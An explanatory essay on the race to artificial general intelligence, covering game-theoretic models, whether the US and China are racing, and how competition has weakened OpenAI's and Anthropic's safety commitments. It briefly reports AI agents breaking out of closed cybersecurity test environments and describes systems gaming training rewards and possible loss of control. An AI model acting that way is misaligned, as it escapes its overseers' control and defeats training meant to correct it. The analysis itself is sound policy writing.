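# The race to artificial general intelligence: why companies and states race, and whether anyone can win

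## What is a race to AGI, and how does it differ from an ordinary arms race?

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a competition to be the first to build AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The competitors are mostly technology companies, and most of the leading ones are American. Governments back these companies, buy from them and regulate them, and American politicians usually describe the race as a contest between the United States and China. In the debate about it, *racing* means speeding up at the expense of safety work, and the alternative, *restraint*, means slowing down or stopping for the sake of safety.

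### The basic terms

AGI is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI by a slightly higher standard, the most competent humans, and reports widely varying forecasts. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it already exists.

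The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers train systems partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of a system's goals, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Loss of control occurs when a system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. Milder failures have already happened. According to Hayum's *Sovereign Agents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, four developers reported in the summer of 2026 that agents had broken out of the closed environments used for cybersecurity tests. The four were Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Guarding against such failures takes time or money, or makes the system perform worse.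 This burden is called the safety tax, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to avoid it.

Unlike a better battery, AI can help to build better AI. If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones, a loop known as an intelligence explosion. This could greatly widen a small lead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the leader is six months ahead of the laggard and that automating research makes progress ten times faster. In the six months before the laggard automates its own research, the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace, so its lead grows from half a year's work to five years' work. The laggard then speeds up too and is still only six months behind on the calendar, but throughout those six months it faces a rival with much more advanced technology.

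The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage". It is far from settled whether automated research would produce one. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and they expect chips, industrial capacity and electricity to limit even an AI that can improve itself.

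### Three kinds of race

People use the word "race" for a marathon, a naval build-up and competition for customers, and they shift between these meanings when they talk about AGI.

The Moon landing was a race with a finish line. *AI Race*, an essay by Prasad and Welch arguing that the United States has to compete, calls this kind of contest "definite". It has a clear end, the result is irreversible, and it doesn't matter afterwards who was ahead at the halfway mark. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compared the contest over AI with the space race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticises the administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Automated research would work as a finish line if the first developer to achieve it pulled away, as in the example above. But nobody knows where that threshold lies. Experts already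 disagree about whether AGI exists, whereas it was clear when astronauts had reached the Moon.

An arms race has no such end. Prasad and Welch give the example of an "indefinite" race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War, in which either side could always answer the other's new ships with more of its own. In such a race, relative position matters at every moment, and any lead can be reversed. AI development is similar in that each generation of models is soon replaced by the next. Even a brief lag could be dangerous, though. Prasad and Welch worry that if China drew level for a time and did not expect the parity to last, its leaders might think they had only a short time to take military action against Taiwan.

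Scholars of arms races use a stricter definition, though, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) found that AI did not meet it. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, took his definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, two or more nations of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending at the same time, at abnormal rates, and because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. To show that AI fell short, Scharre cited an outside estimate of $5 billion for AI-related research in the 2020 US defence budget, about 0.7 percent of the total. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition" between militaries.

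The figures support Scharre's narrow point, but the test counts only military budgets, and most of the money in AI is private. However much companies spend on AGI, none of it would count on Wallace's scale. A technology can also change the balance of power without starting out as a weapon. Scharre notes that industrialisation raised Europe's share of world manufacturing from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

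Companies can also race for a market. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes AI this way, arguing that profit drives the leading companies and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of how well they are doing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares the companies' position to a patent race, with the important difference that the contest is "winner takes more". First place is worth more than second and second more than third, but the runner-up still has something to sell. A company may even do well by staying close behind the technical leader. How much more the winner takes is uncertain in AI, since customers can switch between models fairly easily and care about price and speed as well as ability.

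Much of the disagreement over whether to race is about which kind of contest the race to AGI most resembles, because each calls for a different strategy. If there is a finish line and second place is worthless, a developer should put all its resources into speed. In an open-ended build-up, it only needs to avoid falling dangerously far behind. In a market, customers pay partly for reliability, so at least some safety work pays for itself.

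### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms build-up even when none of them wants to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Bars on the windows protect a household without threatening its neighbors. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Even a state that trusts another's current intentions has reason to worry, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

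Scharre thinks the security dilemma describes military AI better than "arms race" does. He gives the example of an army that lets machines make decisions faster than people can. Its rivals feel they have to do the same, and all of them may end up with less human control over their forces and no advantage over each other. Jervis observed that the dilemma eases when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AGI seems to be a hard case, because from outside, a data centre that serves paying customers looks much like one that designs weapons. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can bring one about, since each side takes the other's new investment as evidence that the race is real.

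None of this proves that competing is a mistake. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in response.

### A game with two players

Game theory can be used to work out when racing is rational. A game has *players*, who each choose a move, and every combination of moves gives each player a *payoff*, a number for how much that player likes the result. In the table, A and B each choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

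| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by restraint. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B faces the same numbers, so both race and both get 3. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If either side switched to restraint, it would drop from 3 to 0. Mutual restraint would give each side 6, but it is not stable, because either side could then get 8 by switching to racing.

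This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it dates from early 1950, when two researchers, Flood and Dresher, had a pair of colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners.

The game changes if racing against a restrained rival brings either player 5 instead of 8 and the other payoffs stay the same. One reason to think the true payoff is lower than 8 is that a developer in a rush might lose control of what it builds, which makes a solo victory worth less. A now does better by restraint if B restrains, getting 6 rather than 5, but still does better by racing if B races. Neither player has a dominant strategy any more. There are now two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

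The changed game is a trust game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if each keeps his post around a stag, but who lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. The players agree on the best outcome but may still fail to reach it. Suppose A believes that B will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 6*p* to A, and racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Restraint is worth more only if *p* is greater than three quarters, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma racing is worth more whatever *p* is. Even in the trust game, a player who is 70 percent sure of the other's good faith should still race.

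The arithmetic also supports Jervis's claim that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. If the payoff for restraining alone in the trust game rises from 0 to 2, A needs to be only a little more than 50 percent sure that B will show restraint. A side that could survive coming second, or catch up soon afterwards, can therefore reasonably hold back even when it has considerable doubts about its rival.

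The number of rounds also matters. Jervis notes that racing is the only rational response in a prisoner's dilemma played once. If the game repeats indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible. Markets and military build-ups have many rounds, but a race with a finish line may have only one. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could turn responsible development into a one-shot game, weakening the incentive to cooperate.

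Real states and companies have more than two moves, and they are rarely sure of their own payoffs, let alone a rival's. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, called both games inadequate for most of the international problems scholars use them to explain. The games still help locate disagreements, because someone who thinks racing is unavoidable and someone who thinks it is foolish often differ over a single cell of the table. More elaborate models, such as the one Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND in 2025, are meant to derive the payoffs from explicit assumptions.

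### Who the players are

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba. The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The Chinese government's aims are disputed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the current race is mostly between American companies.

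A and B in the table could be two companies in California or two nuclear powers. The payoffs would differ, because a company that comes second loses sales, while a state that comes second might, on the more pessimistic forecasts, lose its independence. The remedies would differ too, since a government can impose rules on all the companies in its territory, but no higher authority can impose rules on governments.

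### What winning would require

Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which presupposes that the race can be won. Whether it can be won breaks down into three questions.

For anyone to be first, there would have to be a capability threshold that matters, and the leader would have to reach it without interference. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) expects other powerful states to be highly motivated to seize or destroy such a capability before it could be used against them.

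The first to build AGI might not stay ahead for long. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) observes that victories in the nuclear and space races did not last long or mean much. AI know-how also spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

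The winner of a race to AGI might not control what it builds. The blog essay *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or hostile soldiers. Aguirre lists victory for the AI itself among the race's possible outcomes.

A lasting victory is possible only if the answer to all three questions is yes, but there can be a case for racing without one. Prasad and Welch accept that leads in AI are temporary, and for that reason they want the United States never to lose its lead. They make an exception for the question of control, advising the country to press ahead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming".

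## Are the United States and China in fact racing to AGI?

People who advise the United States never to lose its lead assume that someone is trying to take it. China certainly wants to be strong in AI, but there is less evidence than American speeches suggest that its government is trying to build AGI before the United States does.

### The evidence for a race

American fears date from July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. Its best-known goal, in a translation quoted by Lovely in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, is for Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030 and make China the world's "primary AI innovation center". China was aiming to come first, but the plan's numerical targets look like ordinary industrial policy. The State Council wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely puts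 at about $190 billion. He compares this with a commercial forecast for 2030 of $155 billion for the Chinese market and $224 billion for the American one, and concludes that Beijing was planning for normal growth. The government now puts the country's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to *国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (魏, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. If the two figures measure the same thing, China met its target five years early and without AGI.

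The plainest official call to race for AGI itself came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the top recommendation of its report. The Commission had in mind systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, for evidence of this. He found a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He criticizes the Commission for not showing that China was racing when it had every opportunity to do so, but he does not claim that China isn't racing.

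The Commission has since emphasised other measures. Its ten priorities for 2025, as listed in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, include a new agency for export controls and sanctions and a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. They do not include an AGI programme, although one recommendation on advanced technologies, including AI, is in a classified annex. The 2026 report covers the Chinese military's efforts to obtain Nvidia's best chips at length, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), and the Commission still sees a significant American lead in computing power.

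The Trump administration made racing official policy with its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson quote its opening claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the plan's next sentence, however, the economic and military benefits go to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", which sounds more like a contest for market share than a race to AGI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further and endorsed racing in the strict sense when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

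In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies deliberately slow down. Trump answered the next day that he worried about ceding America's edge over China and that winning would itself help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day later he said "whoever wins AI, wins!" and claimed that the United States was "leading, by a lot, every other country", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. At an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he called his country "the world leader in superintelligence", but he added that Americans had already invented it and that it was already bringing prosperity, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was evidently talking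 about today's AI, so the remark is poor evidence of a race to superintelligence in the usual sense.

Democrats have said much the same. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI "we will fall behind everywhere". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. It treats that belief as part of the background to the controls on chip exports.

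American policy has been less consistent than the speeches. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened those controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it thought the race decided everything. It tightened them again in November 2026. The new rules target smugglers and Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in third countries, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

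### What the Chinese government asks for

The slogan of Chinese AI policy is "AI Plus", meaning the addition of AI to other fields. The State Council launched the programme in August 2025 for science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. On 16 October 2026 it reviewed progress at a meeting led by the premier, Li Qiang. The ministers called AI a "key variable" for the future and resolved that practical use should drive technical innovation, according to *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署* (张, 2026). A week earlier, the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council had jointly told officials to speed up the use of AI in cars, phones and humanoid robots. Pan Helin, an economist on an advisory committee of the industry ministry, told 张 in an interview that China should not become absorbed in pure theory and competition over model size.

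The spending in these announcements has the same focus. *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (祝, 2026) reports that the industry ministry has set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan and published a list of more than 1,000 promising industrial uses, in fields from steel to consumer electronics. Officials are worried about adoption, and have published a figure showing that nearly half of all AI Plus applications have never got past the pilot stage.

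Under employment guidance from October 2026, officials are to introduce AI first in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs and to proceed carefully in labour-intensive industries, according to 經濟通's *國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業，減緩AI應用就業替代影響* (2026). This is limited evidence against a race, because a country could protect factory jobs while its laboratories raced to build AGI. In late November, the National Data Administration issued draft rules on using data to train AI and on companies' liability for what their systems produce, according to 經濟通's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). None of these statements, as the Chinese-language press reported them, names AGI as a goal. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that Chinese policy has been consistent since 2017, with its focus now broadening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

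Beijing has broadened its AI policy without giving up on the frontier. At a meeting on 29 June 2026, the State Council called for faster work on very large computing clusters and promised support for companies' basic research and "frontier exploration", alongside AI Plus. China's computing capacity for AI stands at 2,592 quintillion calculations a second, according to 祝, and the ministry plans for it to grow more than fivefold between 2025 and 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a 1 trillion yuan investment plan announced by the Bank of China. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", as Wong (2025) notes in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*. Large clusters can be used to train a first AGI or to run chatbots for factories, so the building programme is consistent with either aim.

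Xi tells international audiences that countries should share AI. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also asked how people are to "get along with thinking machines", according to the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his appearance as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of Beijing's geopolitical strategy. The foreign ministry has since criticised "malicious competition" and, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*, called AI a common asset of humanity. These statements are weak evidence either way about whether China is racing. A country that is behind gains from open models and from the leading country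 sharing its chips, so it would say the same things whether it had chosen not to race or was racing and losing.

Chinese companies can be more ambitious than their government. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report on Chinese talk of superintelligence as evidence against their view. A company's plan is not a national programme, and American companies announce such goals too. But CERRE describes China's private firms as effectively subordinate to the state's aims, so Beijing could quickly adopt a goal like Alibaba's if it wanted to.

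On this evidence, the two governments are competing, but for somewhat different things. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the Americans as running sprints and the Chinese a marathon. Writing on the eve of a summit at which Trump and Xi were to discuss AI security, he expected Beijing to refuse any request to slow down, even though in many respects it takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the leading country would be ahead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and each could then believe with some reason that it was winning.

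### Who promoted the story of a race

Beijing says so little about AGI that the American certainty about a race needs explaining. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces the claim of a race with China from 2017 onwards through newspaper advertisements, white papers, essays and congressional testimony, and compares it with what the speakers wanted and what they got. One of the four also told the story for a general audience in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

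People who warned about Chinese competition had different aims. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Military suppliers used the argument to ask for a bigger defence budget. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In those years, Scale won a deal worth $249 million and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

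The story of a race also helped justify export controls. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping restrictions on chip exports to China. Transformer connects the policy to three ideas that spread among officials: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would stay dominant. The Trump administration later used the same race as a reason to remove regulations.

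Other researchers have found similar language in companies' policy submissions and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the leading companies' responses to the White House's request for comments on its Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", while Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses congressional hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

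All this shows who used the story and who gained from it, but not that they were insincere. Transformer grants that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Amodei's behavior is hard to explain by cynicism alone. The article describes him as a leading promoter of the race with China, yet he also proposed in September 2026 that his own industry slow down. A cynic could reply that controls on China's chips protect Anthropic from competitors, and Vice President JD Vance has said that companies begging for regulation feel to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Public statements can't settle whether the cynics are right.

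The sequence of events also does not prove that lobbying caused the policies. American officials had their own reasons to worry about China, starting with the 2017 plan, and might have restricted chips even if no company had lobbied them. There is no comparison case without lobbying to test this. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded some of the think tanks that the article describes as shaping Biden's policy.

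A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat, most famously the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. They think some advocates believe the story and others may be exaggerating it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a separate work that they quote, goes further and says the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That fits what the Chinese government has published, though Beijing could have plans that it keeps secret.

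### How a belief in a race can create one

Arbel and Tokson call this kind of self-fulfilling belief a "hyperstition". The trust game shows how it could happen. In that game, holding back was the better choice only for a side more than 75 percent sure that the other would do the same. Suppose that both sides start out 80 percent sure, so both hold back. Speeches and lobbying then persuade American leaders that the figure is really 70 percent, which makes racing their better choice. Chinese leaders see the new investment and the chip controls, become less sure of American restraint, and start racing as well. The American forecast has come true, although China had no intention of racing when the Americans made it and neither side has changed which outcome it prefers.

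Parts of this sequence are visible. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), American controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and Chinese developers adapted by using hardware that complied with the rules, models that needed less computing power, and better software. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which each round of American restrictions leaves China cornered and looking for leverage, possibly even in the Taiwan Strait. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报. The new American chip rules followed a month later.

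The mechanism can't explain everything, though. The State Council published its plan five years before the chip controls of 2022, so those controls did not create China's wish to lead. Cheaper models and domestic chips are also as useful for AI Plus as for a race to AGI. American pressure is more likely to change how dangerous China's leaders think it would be to come second. Rendall and colleagues think that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

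### What if China changes its mind?

Arbel and Tokson say that the race "isn't real" because it has no finish line and know-how spreads quickly, not because they are relying on Chinese goodwill. The copying of o1 was only one example of that spread. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its models' answers. In Arbel and Tokson's view, a country could win a lasting victory only by conquering its rival or wrecking its ability to do AI research, and politicians who want that should admit it. Otherwise, a lead in AI is worth having, as it is in any industry, but it does not justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines and power plants.

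They concede that some leads do last. The United States has stayed ahead in stealth aircraft for decades, and the machines that make the most advanced chips have proved just as hard to copy, because both depend on factories, capital and skills that nobody can download. This matters because the Commission sees a significant American advantage in chips.

Their argument doesn't answer one objection. Beijing could decide to race at a single meeting, but a country that has let its chips, data centres and models fall behind needs years to recover. Slowing down merely because China seems uninterested in AGI today would therefore be unwise. Amodei reasons this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that provoked Trump. In Bauschard's summary, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that Chinese projects could overtake them and China could dominate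 them militarily. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination, since drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained people.

The objection is a good reason not to stake national security on another government's present intentions. It is a much weaker reason to go as fast as possible, because the leader needs enough time to notice a change and respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is eight months ahead and stops completely, and China then advances at the pace the Americans used to keep. If the Americans need three months to notice and two more to get back to full speed, they still lead by three months. If they had started only four months ahead, they would now be a month behind. They could also lose a longer lead if China had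 automated its research and was moving faster than they ever did.

It may be hard to tell whether China has begun racing to AGI, because AI Plus already calls for the large clusters, extra electricity and better data that a race would need. Rendall and colleagues look for the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't yet see them at anything like that level. China's proposed export list is a step in that direction, but it leaves out technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Chinese leaders have the same difficulty judging US intentions, because a new president can undo the last one's restraint.

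## Why do AI companies race each other, and what does racing do to their safety commitments?

The race between companies is easier to document than the one between governments. AI companies publish their safety policies, and in the second half of 2026 several of them announced that they were slowing down. Their leaders have also explained at length why they think they have to take part.

### What a company gains by being early

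Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are expensive to train, and spending more on them improves them considerably. While Dario Amodei still worked at OpenAI, his team found that a model's performance depends in a regular way on its size, the amount of training data and the *compute*, or computing power, used to train it. The team called these relationships scaling laws. A company with a product on the market can put its revenue into the next, larger training run, and the better model brings in more customers. A latecomer has to raise the same money before it has anything to sell.

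Investors supply money too, hoping for future profits. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest such offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its market value reached $2 trillion that day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Shareholders who pay these prices are counting on the company to stay at or near the front. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes investors pressing the leading laboratories to release new models as quickly as possible.

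Chips and experienced engineers are scarce, and safety work takes both away from building the next model. In 2026 OpenAI extended automated monitoring to many more of its models' activities. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute needed for the activities it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If it covered everything, a fixed stock of chips would do about a sixth less work. Leading the race may also help a company hire. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI claimed that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, so even a researcher who cares mainly about safety has a reason to join a leading company.

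Because customers switch so easily, a company gains most from a new model while it is the best one on sale. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so that time is short. In a hypothetical case where a rival overtakes the model four months after it is ready, delaying its release by six weeks uses up more than a third of that time.

Companies also hope that AI will speed up their own research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason, ABC News reports. A company can use a new model for research before selling it, so delaying internal use may set it back more than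 delaying a product. The estimate covers only one company, though, and much of AI research is not well specified.

### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

People who feared AGI founded companies to build it for a reason other than money. They assumed that someone would build AGI whatever they did. If so, it is better for careful people to be in the lead, and staying out on principle only leaves the field to others.

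OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. That year, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because advocating for safety would not be enough.

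Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the company as a middle way. He thinks that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

Critics object that each safer entrant adds another competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic joined Google, and each of the three had a reason to hurry because of the other two. The usual reply is that a careful leader can set standards that others copy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". For example, when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In this case the shortage of staff, which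 usually pushes companies to hurry, favours safety.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but doubts that it justifies the strategy. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place.

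An example with invented numbers illustrates what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a careless company is certain to build AGI first if no careful company enters the race, and has a 20 percent chance of losing control of it. A careful company then joins, with an even chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of losing control if it wins. Its arrival makes the careless company hurry, raising that company's risk to 30 percent. The overall risk is still 20 percent, the average of the two. If the careless company copies enough of its rival's safeguards to cut its risk to 24 percent, the overall risk falls to 17 percent. If instead it copies nothing, and competition weakens the careful company's safeguards until its risk reaches 16 percent, the overall risk rises to 23 percent.

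There is some evidence that safety practices get copied. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company safety frameworks, of which Anthropic's was an early example, have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. How much AI companies have sped each other up is guesswork, because nobody can observe how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI, or OpenAI without Anthropic. It is easier to check how well the careful companies have kept their own promises under pressure.

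### What the companies promised

In its charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

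The clause follows from the idea that AGI needs a careful developer, which need not be OpenAI. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. Its leaders would have to admit that a competitor was both ahead of them and trustworthy, just when AGI seemed closest. If they judged the competitor careless, the clause would not apply.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI cited its charter's promise to step aside, along with a cap on its shareholders' returns, as a protection against racing. It has since restructured as a for-profit company without the cap. It also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise, according to Euronews (2026). The old charter was still on its website in June, so it's unclear whether the promise stands.

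By 2025 OpenAI was also planning for careless rivals. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When it announced that year's update, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

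These constraints are real, but the one on overall risk may be weak. Once a rival has released a model that gives anyone dangerous help, OpenAI can argue that releasing a second such model adds little risk. Other companies could then cite OpenAI's model to justify releasing their own. If the other companies stay slightly more careful than the least careful one, and that one keeps lowering its standards, all of them can end up much less careful than when they started without any of them breaking a promise.

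Anthropic had made a stricter promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It committed to pausing, regardless of what rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the decision as a response to a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive quoted by Semafor said more bluntly that unilateral commitments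 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

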